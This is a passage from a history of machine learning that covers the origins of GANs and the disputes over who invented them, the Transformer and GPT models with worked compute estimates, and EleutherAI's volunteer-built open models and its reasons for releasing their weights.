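Olli Niemitalo, who was not a neural-network researcher, had described much the same arrangement in a 2010 blog post, which he later reproduced on Stack Exchange. He wanted to fill in missing parts of pictures, such as a patch of lawn hidden by a smudge. No network can predict the position of every blade of grass, so one trained for pixel-by-pixel accuracy would tend to produce a flat, average green. Niemitalo proposed training a classifier alongside the generator to tell original patches from generated ones, and rewarding the generator when the classifier mistook its patches for originals. He had already outlined the idea for sound recordings in an online chat in January 2006.

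Niemitalo's design had no random input and used a different error formula, which makes it closest to what researchers now call a conditional GAN. He never had time to build it. An expert whom a friend consulted told him that training two networks was not worthwhile when one could do the job. Goodfellow heard a similar objection in the bar. Niemitalo does not think that Goodfellow knew of his post, and he wrote that seeing Goodfellow's tutorial in 2017 "totally made my day".

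Jürgen Schmidhuber (2019), whose Swiss laboratory had produced the DanNet image networks, makes the more contentious claim in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* that GANs are a special case of a system he described in 1990. In that system, one network chooses actions and another predicts their effects. Training rewards the first network for the second one's errors, so it learns to choose actions whose effects the second cannot yet predict. According to Schmidhuber, the action in a GAN is to produce an image, and the effect is a single bit, 1 if the image belongs to the training set and 0 if not.

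He also sees a close relation between GANs and his 1991 method, predictability minimization. In it, one network encodes data as a set of numbers, and a second learns to predict each number from the others. Training the first network to make those predictions fail makes the numbers statistically independent.

Schmidhuber reviewed the GAN paper for the conference and, by Goodfellow's account, asked for the method to be renamed "inverse PM". In the published version, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that GANs differ from predictability minimization (PM), an older method, in three ways: competition is the only training signal in a GAN but a side condition in PM, the networks in a GAN compete over a whole image instead of single numbers, and only the GAN is a minimax game. Schmidhuber rejects the first and third points. He quotes his 1996 and 1999 papers, which state that one network maximises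 essentially the same function that the other minimises. The quotations support him on the third point.

Goodfellow replied in March 2017, in an answer reproduced on Stack Exchange, that he saw no significant connection between predictability minimization and GANs. He had asked the conference organisers whether a committee could judge the complaint, but they told him no such procedure existed. He and Schmidhuber planned a joint paper on the similarities and differences, but Schmidhuber published his 2019 paper alone. Goodfellow did not address the 1990 curiosity system, which is the closer parallel, in his reply.

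Schmidhuber has a good case that the competition between two networks is much older than 2014, but a weaker one that he had already invented GANs. To turn his 1990 system into a GAN, he has to add a store of real images and a rule that regularly substitutes them for generated ones. He acknowledges that, as far as he knows, no paper on predictability minimization explicitly proposed using it to generate data. Goodfellow and his co-authors contributed a short training procedure, an analysis of its ideal behaviour, working code and generated images. They also had far better hardware. By Schmidhuber's estimate, computing cost about a million times more when he ran his first experiments on predictability minimization than it did around 2019.

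Somebody else would probably have built a GAN before long. Goodfellow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that another group, working on adapting networks to new kinds of data, had thought of a very similar game before his paper appeared. But Niemitalo's post had been public for four years without anyone taking it up, which makes this less certain.

### From digits to photographs

Other groups took more than four years to turn the idea into convincing photographs. In 2015 Remi Denton, Soumith Chintala and colleagues at Facebook built LAPGAN, which started with a coarse picture and added detail in stages. That November, Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Chintala released DCGAN, a convolutional design that trained reliably enough for many later researchers to build on. Radford later led the work on GPT-1.

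The best-known faces generated by GANs came from the chipmaker Nvidia. In 2017 its researchers generated portraits of imaginary celebrities, and in December 2018 Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila introduced StyleGAN, which made 1024 × 1024 pixel faces that many people could not tell from photographs. They trained it for about a week on eight of Nvidia's V100 GPUs. If the chips reached 40% of their peak speed, the training run used roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 65 times as much as AlexNet's. For StyleGAN2, a year later, the Nvidia team reported that the whole project had used 132 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which training the final face model took only 0.68.

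BigGAN (2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, generated all the kinds of object in the ImageNet contest instead of only faces, and needed much more hardware. Andrew Brock, a doctoral student interning at DeepMind, and two co-authors trained it on 128 to 512 cores of Google's TPU chips, mostly for one or two days. By the same estimation method, the largest runs used 1 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, at least 30 times as much as StyleGAN. Both papers had three authors, but each team worked for a company that designed its own AI chips.

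Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, have since displaced GANs as the main method of generating images. Goodfellow told Bauman in 2025 that this was largely because training one network inside another is difficult, which had been his friends' original objection. GANs are now used mainly as components of other systems. Many image generators still use a discriminator for part of their training; in Stable Diffusion, it helps train the network that compresses images.

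### The deepfakes of 2017

In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. The face-swapping software that spread that winter used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. It trained one encoder on the faces of two people and a separate decoder for each person. To make a fake, it encoded a frame showing the first person and rebuilt it with the second person's decoder, which kept the expression and changed the face. This early software did not use a GAN, though people often blame GANs for the videos. Hobbyists added a discriminator to some later versions to sharpen the results.

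The code needed only a gaming GPU, free software and a few hundred pictures of the victim, which were easy to find online if the victim was famous. In January 2018 another hobbyist packaged it as FakeApp, a program for people who could not write code, and Reddit banned the main forum a few weeks later. MIT Technology Review wrote that month that GANs had not created the problem but would make it worse. People who ran fake social-media accounts did later use StyleGAN to generate portraits that no image search could trace. But stopping research on GANs in 2014 would not have prevented the first deepfakes, because their maker had combined older methods that were already public.

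## The Transformer and GPT-1: small groups inside large companies, 2017–2018

In 2017, eight researchers at Google built the Transformer, a neural network design for processing sequences such as sentences, to translate between languages. Google was one of the richest companies in the world, but the team trained the Transformer on a single machine. A year later, four researchers at OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, used the design for GPT-1, the first of the language models that led to ChatGPT. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and far smaller than Google, but it had wealthy backers.

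### The trouble with reading in order

Most of the best translation programs before 2017 used recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, stored as a list of numbers. It cannot process the 50th word until it has the summary from the 49th, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in a row, however many processors are free. That wastes most of a GPU's capacity for parallel arithmetic. Information from the first word also has to persist through 49 updates to affect the 50th.

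In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave a recurrent translation network a mechanism called attention, which let it look back at any word of the original sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent part and built the whole network around attention.

### Attention, worked out for two words

A Transformer represents each word (strictly, each token) as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, the program multiplies this list by three sets of learned weights to get three new lists. The query represents the information that would help to interpret the word, the key represents the information that the word can supply, and the value is that information itself. The layer then computes

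Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and d is the length of each query. QKᵀ is a table of scores, one for every pair of words. The program computes each score by multiplying the matching numbers in a query and a key and adding up the products. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Multiplying the weights by V gives a weighted average of the values.

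Take the phrase "river bank". German has one word for the side of a river (*Ufer*) and another for the financial kind of bank (*Bank*), so a translation program has to combine the two English words. These numbers are invented, with d = 4:

| | Query | Key | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| river | not needed here | (0, 2, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 2, 0) |
| bank | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 3, 1) | (0, 4, 2, 0) |

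The query for "bank" scores 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 against the key for "river" and 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2 against its own key. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 1. Since e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, the weights are 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 ≈ 0.27. The new list for "bank" is

0.73 × (4, 0, 2, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 4, 2, 0) ≈ (2.9, 1.1, 2, 0)

Most of it now comes from "river", and later layers can use it to choose *Ufer*.

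Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. If the numbers in the queries and keys vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, each of the d products adds 1 to the variance of the score, so a typical score before the division is about √d. The Google team used d = 64, which makes that score 8, and a word with that score would outweigh a word with a score of 0 by about 3,000 to 1. Softmax is nearly flat in that range, which slows learning, just as it did with the S-shaped units that AlexNet replaced.

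Each layer runs eight of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel with separate weights, so that they can pick up different relations between words. A version with only one head translated noticeably worse. The formula doesn't depend on word order, so the program also adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

The gain in speed comes from QKᵀ, a single matrix multiplication that covers all pairs of words at once. An attention layer takes the same small number of successive steps for a sentence of any length. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that it needs on the order of n²D operations for n words represented by D numbers each, while a recurrent layer needs on the order of nD². For 50 words and D = 512, that is 1.3 million operations for the attention layer and 13 million for the recurrent layer. The advantage disappears when n exceeds D, and the n² term later meant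 that very long documents required a large amount of computation.

Training can process the output sentence in parallel too, because the program already has the correct translation. It only has to hide the later words from each position by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. When the trained model translates a new sentence, it still produces one word at a time.

### Eight authors and one machine

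"Attention Is All You Need" lists its eight authors in random order and describes what each did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer devised scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested variants, and Jones also wrote the first codebase. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, an undergraduate intern, replaced that codebase with a faster one.

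The Transformer team trained every model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours, and the large model, with 213 million, took three and a half days. The table compares the Transformer with the strongest earlier systems. BLEU measures how closely a program's translations match human ones, and an ensemble combines several networks. The compute figures are the paper's own.

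| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | FLOP, English–French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoE (Google) | 26.0 | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble (Google) | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble (Facebook) | 26.4 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is stronger because even the base model beat every earlier ensemble. One passage in the paper gives the large model's French score as 41.0 instead of 41.8, and the lower score would put it behind the two ensembles.

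The Transformer's compute figures are probably too high. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the peak speed of the eight GPUs together at 8.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the team was assuming about 90% of peak, when 30–50% is typical. Counting the arithmetic gives a lower answer. Each of the large model's 300,000 training steps used about 25,000 tokens in each language, and each token passed through roughly half of the parameters:

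6 × 213 million × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is 37% of what the GPUs could have done at full speed. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper together used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 85 times as much as AlexNet's final run. Krizhevsky's two gaming cards could have done nearly that much in his year of experiments.

The hardware was therefore small for 2017, and the Transformer needed less of it than competing methods did. Later measurements showed that the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows with compute, which nobody could have seen from these runs.

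Other groups were also trying to eliminate recurrence. Facebook's ConvS2S and DeepMind's ByteNet used convolutional layers, which process all positions in parallel but need several layers to connect distant words. Even without the Transformer, someone would probably have replaced recurrent networks soon, though perhaps with a design that improved less as it grew.

### GPT-1: next words first, then the task

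Ilya Sutskever, who had co-written the AlexNet paper, was by then OpenAI's chief researcher. He knew the Transformer team from his time at Google, and soon after their paper came out, he suggested that his colleague Alec Radford, who had designed DCGAN, work on the idea. The two wrote the GPT-1 paper with Karthik Narasimhan and Tim Salimans in 2018. According to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), the name stood for "generatively pretrained transformer".

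The project addressed a shortage of labelled data. A program that judges whether one sentence follows from another needs thousands of hand-labelled examples, while unlabelled text is plentiful. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues therefore split training into two stages.

In the first stage, called pretraining, the network learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure novels. Training maximised the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens). If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds log 0.25 ≈ −1.39 to the sum, and at 0.5 it adds −0.69. No one had to label the data, because the correct answer was always the next token in the text. Radford and colleagues chose books because their long continuous passages let the model learn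 connections across many sentences.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, the team added one small output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples of a task, usually for only three epochs. They rewrote every task as a single stretch of text so that the network hardly had to change. To test whether one sentence followed from another, for example, they joined the two with a separating marker. For a multiple-choice question, they ran the model once for each possible answer and compared the results.

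GPT-1 is a Transformer with 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and a window of 512 tokens. Each layer has about 7.1 million weights (12 × 768²), and the table that turns each of some 40,000 tokens into a list of 768 numbers adds about 31 million. The total is close to the 117 million parameters OpenAI later reported.

Pretraining took a month on a single machine with eight GPUs. OpenAI calculated the compute by multiplying 8 GPUs by 30 days, 12 × 10¹² FLOP/s and 33% of peak, which comes to 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The other method roughly agrees. The books came to about 5 gigabytes, or perhaps 1.1 billion tokens, and the network went through them 100 times:

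6 × 117 million × 1.1 billion × 100 ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

GPT-1 set new records on 9 of the 12 datasets in the paper. It raised the best accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story from 77.6% to 86.5%, and on English exams for Chinese schoolchildren from 53.3% to 59.0%. Gains on several other tests were only a point or two. GPT-1 still needed labelled data for fine-tuning, and it scored below older systems on the other three datasets, including one with only 2,490 training examples, where it scored 56.0% against 61.7%.

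In a side experiment that turned out to matter more for later work, OpenAI found that GPT-1 could do some tasks without any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. This was right about 80% of the time, no better than simple older methods, but results of this kind improved steadily as the language model did.

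### Two people with nearly the same idea

Five months before GPT-1, two researchers outside the large companies showed that pretraining on ordinary text could help with other tasks. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) describes their method, ULMFiT. Jeremy Howard worked at fast.ai, a small teaching and research group, and at the University of San Francisco. Sebastian Ruder was at a research centre in Galway, Ireland, and at a start-up called Aylien. Howard developed the algorithm, and Ruder ran the experiments and did most of the writing.

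They trained an existing three-layer recurrent network to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia, about a tenth as much text as the books used to train GPT-1. They then continued this training on text from the target task, such as film reviews, and finally trained the network to classify that text.

Earlier attempts had often failed because fine-tuning wiped out what the network had learned. Howard and Ruder's main contribution was a set of ways to prevent this. They changed the early layers, which hold the most general knowledge, in smaller steps than the later ones. In the last stage, they first trained only the final layer, then added the others one at a time.

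ULMFiT reduced errors by 18–24% on most of the six datasets tested. On film reviews, its error rate was 4.6%, against 5.9% for the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-1 extended Howard and Ruder's work. The idea dates back to a 2015 paper by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google, but their version needed millions of documents from the target subject. GPT-1 added the Transformer and a wider range of tasks, since Howard and Ruder had only classified text. Howard and Ruder showed that two people without a rich employer could establish the principle, but their recurrent network was poorly suited to enormous growth, and they lacked the means to attempt it.

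### What the employers supplied

Many university laboratories could have afforded a machine with eight GPUs in 2017. Google's larger contribution to the Transformer was its staff, because a university could have employed one or two of the eight people involved, but hardly all of them. Uszkoreit had tried attention without recurrence in 2016 with other colleagues, who then left the research to put the results into Google's products. He persuaded Polosukhin to join him over lunch in a company café, and Vaswani, who worked in the building next door, joined too. Kaiser and Gomez merged their own related project with the team's. The early models only equalled the best recurrent ones. Then Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, overheard the team talking in a corridor, joined them and wrote his own version of the code, which performed much better.

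The software also came from inside the company. Vaswani and colleagues credit Kaiser and Gomez's library, tensor2tensor, with "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". Google published the code, so outsiders could build on it.

The team could also use its machines for experiments that might fail. The paper reports 18 variants of the base model, which would have taken nine days to train on the machine at about 12 hours each. Barnett's total includes these variants but not abandoned designs or earlier research, so the team used more compute than he counted, by an unknown amount. As he points out, even the real figure would not show how much compute the discovery required, because a team with fewer resources might have used less.

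The most important thing an employer could offer the GPT-1 team was the chance to build a larger version. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had used only commodity hardware and a few thousand books, which suggested "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data. Google had far more of both, but it did not take up Shazeer's proposal to train a huge Transformer to replace its search index, which even Kaiser thought ridiculous. In October 2018 four Google researchers introduced BERT, a Transformer that learned to fill in missing words. Its larger version used about six times as much compute as GPT-1. OpenAI continued to train its model to predict the next word and made it much bigger.

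### From four authors to thirty-one

| Model | Authors | Parameters | Training text | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 4 | 117 million | 5 GB of books | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 6 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 31 | 175 billion | 570 GB of web pages, plus books and Wikipedia | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

GPT-2 was still the work of a small team. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) kept nearly the same design as GPT-1 and trained it at four sizes, the smallest equivalent to the original. One of their tests, LAMBADA, involves predicting the last word of a passage, which readers can do only by following the whole passage. Without fine-tuning, the smallest model got 46% right and the largest 63%. All four models were still improving when training stopped.

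Training now took more than one machine. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that GPT-2 was trained for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, at a cost of about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). His price of $8 an hour per device was Google's rate for a board with a peak speed of 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30% of peak, 32 boards would have performed about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a week, which is the basis of the estimate in the table. Radford, Wu and colleagues thanked ten Google employees by name, including Shazeer, for help with the training infrastructure. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model in three hours, for about $73, that scored higher than GPT-2.

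GPT-3 came two years after GPT-1 and used about 3,800 times as much compute. The machine that trained GPT-1 would have needed more than 300 years to train GPT-3. Epoch AI found that the compute used for AI training in general grew 4.4-fold a year, which would have meant about a 19-fold increase over those two years. GPT-1 was a modest training run for its time, and OpenAI reached the frontier two models later with GPT-3.

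In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues describe their approach as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2. GPT-3 got 76% right on the LAMBADA benchmark, and 86% when the researchers put a few solved examples before the question. Carrying out the work took a large organisation. Seven people built the large models and the systems for training them, and six others tuned OpenAI's computer clusters. One wrote fast low-level code for the GPUs. Others collected data, tested the model on volunteers or studied how criminals might misuse it. Microsoft provided the cluster, and the researchers also thank OpenAI's entire infrastructure and supercomputing teams, most of whose members are not among the paper's 31 authors. A participant in a workshop on such models compared the work to experiments at large particle accelerators, according to *Understanding the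 Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

Repeating a training run had also become a serious expense. Krizhevsky could have retrained his model to correct a mistake in under a week. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove standard test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in. By the time they found it, retraining the model would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect on each test and omitted several results.

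## EleutherAI: volunteers who rebuilt large language models in the open, 2020–2022

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the weights and sold access to the model. Two months later a group of strangers on a chat server, soon named EleutherAI, set out to build their own version and give it away. They never trained a model as large as GPT-3, but they assembled the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and released three generations of open-weight language models: GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Almost all of them worked without a salary, using computers that belonged to Google and CoreWeave, a cloud company.

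### A chat server and some borrowed chips

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service. In a retrospective a year later, the group traced the project to a message Leahy posted on someone else's server, where another member replied "this but unironically". The new server was originally called LibreAI, and the name EleutherAI comes from the ancient Greek for liberty.

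Leahy provided the computing power through a Google research programme that gave him free use of TPUs, Google's AI chips. In 2019 he had spent about two weeks trying to rebuild GPT-2 on them. He decided not to release the result after people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, persuaded him that it would set a bad precedent. He still had access to the chips in 2020. The founders did not expect to get far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

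Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by five participants. Laurence Golding, a web developer, joined out of boredom after seeing a Reddit post and spent a month collecting and cleaning text. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate who joined to watch, became one of three lead authors of the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B.

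Members chose their own work. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, recruited helpers in the chat, and then asked for a share of the group's computers. Nearly all of this happened in writing in public channels, so a newcomer could read a project's history and start contributing. Larger projects had clearer roles. On GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, Black was the lead developer and Stella Biderman was the lead scientist and project manager.

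The arrangement had weaknesses. Phang and colleagues report that volunteers lost interest, delivered late or never delivered. Better-funded laboratories could also take an idea from the public discussions and publish it first.

### The Pile

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the group had to collect its own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as 825 gibibytes (about 886 billion bytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources. Ordinary web pages make up 18% of the text used in training, medical papers 14% and books 12%. The rest includes computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Each training pass through the collection includes some of the better sources two or three times.

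To test this mixture, the group trained a GPT-2-sized network on the Pile and two others on collections of web text. They measured how many bits each network needed, on average, to encode a byte of new text. A network that predicts text well needs fewer bits. On computer code, the Pile network needed 0.56 bits per byte, against 0.93 for the network trained on unfiltered web text. On web pages, the difference was much smaller, at 1.00 against 1.03. The test favoured the Pile network because the new text came from the same 22 sources as the Pile.

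Some of those sources were legally and ethically doubtful. The book collection, Books3, came from a private file-sharing site. By the group's own strict count, five of the 22 sources neither complied with a website's terms of service nor had the writers' consent. Gao and colleagues argued that US copyright law allowed this kind of non-commercial use, and that it was better to document questionable material than to remove it. They also accepted that the Pile might hasten dangerous AI systems, but thought halting the technology was nearly impossible.

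### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

The first models took a long time because TPUs then required an obscure and poorly documented Google programming library. The group trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, but considered them practice and left them on a hard drive for months. They released the weights on 21 March 2021 and were surprised by how many people wanted them. The larger model processed 420 billion tokens during training, according to *GPT-Neo 2.7B*, a description EleutherAI published with the weights.

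GPT-J followed in June 2021 and was nearly a one-person project. Ben Wang wrote its training program using JAX, a newer Google library, and Aran Komatsuzaki advised on the experiments. On the same hardware, Wang's program trained a 6-billion-parameter model slightly faster than the old code had trained one of 2.7 billion. Part of the gain came from computing two steps of each Transformer layer in parallel instead of in sequence.

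GPT-J also marks word order differently from the original Transformer, which adds a pattern of numbers to each word. Wang used rotary embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues had just published. The program splits the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the word's position. The attention score depends on the angle between a query's arrows and a key's. If each position adds 10°, a query at position 7 turns by 70° and a key at position 4 by 40°. This 30° difference is the same for any query three places after a key, so the network can learn relations between neighbouring words that hold anywhere in a text.

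EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B* gives the model 6.05 billion parameters and 402 billion training tokens, so the short rule puts its training compute at

6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

Wang trained GPT-J for about five weeks on a TPU v3-256, which has 32 boards, according to InfoQ (2021). OpenAI had used 32 boards of the same kind for a week to train GPT-2. In five weeks at full speed, Wang's boards would have performed 4.1 × 10²² FLOP. They achieved about 36% of that, which is a normal fraction. At the $8 an hour per board that Google charged for GPT-2's training, GPT-J would have cost about $215,000.

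### GPT-NeoX-20B

The group trained its last and largest model on 12 CoreWeave servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each (Black, Biderman and colleagues, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). It spent two weeks getting the network between the servers to perform properly, and started training in late 2021.

The volunteers saved copies of the weights throughout training but had not set aside enough storage, so someone had to move old copies elsewhere by hand. More than once everybody forgot, and the run crashed. By the time they found a mistake in the code that defines the layers, it was too late to start again, though smaller experiments later suggested that it made no difference. After training, a bug in the program that merged the pieces of the model lowered its scores, and the group published a comparison that understated the model's performance before finding the cause.

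The original plan was to stop after one pass through the Pile, or about 300 billion tokens. The model was still improving, so the group continued. The sources disagree about where it stopped: EleutherAI gave 400 billion tokens in its second retrospective, while the paper's 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens make 472 billion. On the higher number,

6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP

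The hardware record supports 472 billion tokens. Each of the 96 GPUs performed 1.17 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 1,830 hours, or 7.4 × 10²² FLOP in all. Training usually takes six operations per parameter per token, but the program saved memory by discarding intermediate results and repeating the forward pass to recover them, which added two more. At eight operations, training 20 billion parameters on 472 billion tokens takes 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, while 400 billion tokens would take only 6.4 × 10²².

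Black and colleagues also recorded the machine time spent on experiments and testing, which developers rarely publish. It was equivalent to 920 hours, so the final run took two-thirds of the total. By contrast, Nvidia's final StyleGAN2 face model accounted for about half a percent of that project's electricity. The NeoX figure leaves out what the group had learned from GPT-Neo and GPT-J, but most of the gap is probably because Nvidia was inventing a method and EleutherAI was copying one. The volunteers lacked the resources to search for good training settings, so they interpolated between those OpenAI had published for the 13- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3.

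OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at several sizes, so EleutherAI's models can be compared with it fairly directly. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two things an ambiguous sentence refers to, so guessing scores 50%. None of the models were given solved examples first.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | LAMBADA | Winogrande |
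| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 420 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 62.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3, small version | 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 67.1% | 62.3% |
| GPT-J | 6.05 billion | 402 billion | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-3, small version | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² FLOP | 72.0% | 66.1% |
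| GPT-3, medium version | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 72.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-3, full size | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 76.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-Neo was clearly worse than OpenAI's model of the same size, despite using about 40% more compute. GPT-J roughly matched its counterpart. GPT-NeoX-20B scored slightly below a smaller GPT-3 model on these two tests, though OpenAI and EleutherAI ran them slightly differently and a gap of about a point means little.

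The Pile's technical text also seems to have helped with arithmetic. GPT-NeoX-20B got 57% of two-digit additions right. The full-size GPT-3 got 77%, and the version OpenAI sold as Curie, which probably had 6.7 billion parameters, got 2.5%. Black and colleagues warned against reading this as general skill at arithmetic, since GPT-J did best on the sums that appeared most often in the Pile. They could not afford OpenAI's fees for a full set of tests in which GPT-3 was given solved examples first.

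### What the lenders wanted

Google's TPU Research Cloud gives researchers free use of a cluster of more than 1,000 TPU devices. In return, according to Google's *TPU Research Cloud* page, they must publish their results, for example as a paper, a blog post or open-source code, give Google detailed feedback on the chips, and agree to follow its AI principles. Participants pay for storage and for the small ordinary computers that control the TPUs, but Google says these costs are generally minimal.

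Google was thus supporting a free imitation of a competitor's product, without comment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called this "quite mysterious" in his newsletter, *Import AI 253* (Clark, 2021), and wondered who at Google had provided the compute and whether the company's policy was to let such models spread. EleutherAI, unlike Google, had published its reasons. A likely explanation is that nobody senior at Google had made a decision about it. The programme existed to get researchers using TPUs, and GPT-J was good publicity for them.

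CoreWeave's deal was more deliberate. Biderman announced the terms on the server in January 2021, the day after the group published the Pile. CoreWeave would supply the GPUs for a model on GPT-3's scale. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side paid the other. Biderman told members that CoreWeave was keen on open-source code and on breaking Microsoft's monopoly.

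CoreWeave also got a product to sell. When CoreWeave (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February, customers could already pay to use it through GooseAI, a service it ran with the start-up Anlatan and advertised as up to 70% cheaper than OpenAI's. The weights became public a week later. Assuming an A100 rented for $2 an hour, the machine time for the final run and the experiments was worth about $530,000.

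On the four measures of smallness, EleutherAI is almost the reverse of the Transformer team. It spent almost nothing and had no large institution behind it. Small groups did the decisive work. GPT-J had two authors, and GPT-NeoX-20B had three lead authors among 17. But training took a lot of hardware. GPT-J used about 175 times as much compute as GPT-1, more than any group of hobbyists could have paid for. Those who lent the hardware did not direct the research, but they determined how large the models could be.

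### Why nobody trained the full-size model

By mid-2021 the group had code that could train a model with 175 billion parameters, but not the hardware. A worldwide shortage of GPUs delayed CoreWeave's cluster for months, and the finished cluster was too small. Training a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, while repeating some calculations to save memory, takes 8 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 4.2 × 10²³ operations. At the speed the cluster's 96 GPUs reached with GPT-NeoX-20B, that would have taken 14 months without a break, compared with two and a half months for the 20-billion-parameter model.

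Leahy and Black then left to start Conjecture, an AI-safety company, in March 2022. Wang and Gao joined OpenAI, and most of the members who worked on image generation went to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. EleutherAI later explained the departures by saying that it had been teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Leahy complained that volunteers won't do boring tasks.

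By then the goal mattered less, because other groups had built models of GPT-3's size. In 2022 Meta gave researchers access to OPT-175B, and BigScience, an international project with about a thousand participants, released BLOOM. Biderman and other EleutherAI members worked on BLOOM, which BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer. GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest freely available language model in February 2022, was tied for sixth at the end of the year.

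### The argument over releasing the weights

Leahy had held back his copy of GPT-2, so the group knew the objections to releasing large models. It released larger ones mainly because safety researchers needed them. In a 2021 post, EleutherAI argued that studying how a model works internally requires its weights, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. It also argued that a model the size of GPT-3 was safe enough to study, because GPT-3 had been in use for a year without a catastrophe. The group added that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

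The post also claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple the method was. It argued that well-funded organisations could now build their own models, and that if volunteers with donated compute could do it, "then just about anyone can". Black and colleagues later added that the most aggressive AI companies already had better models, so a release would mostly help people with less money.

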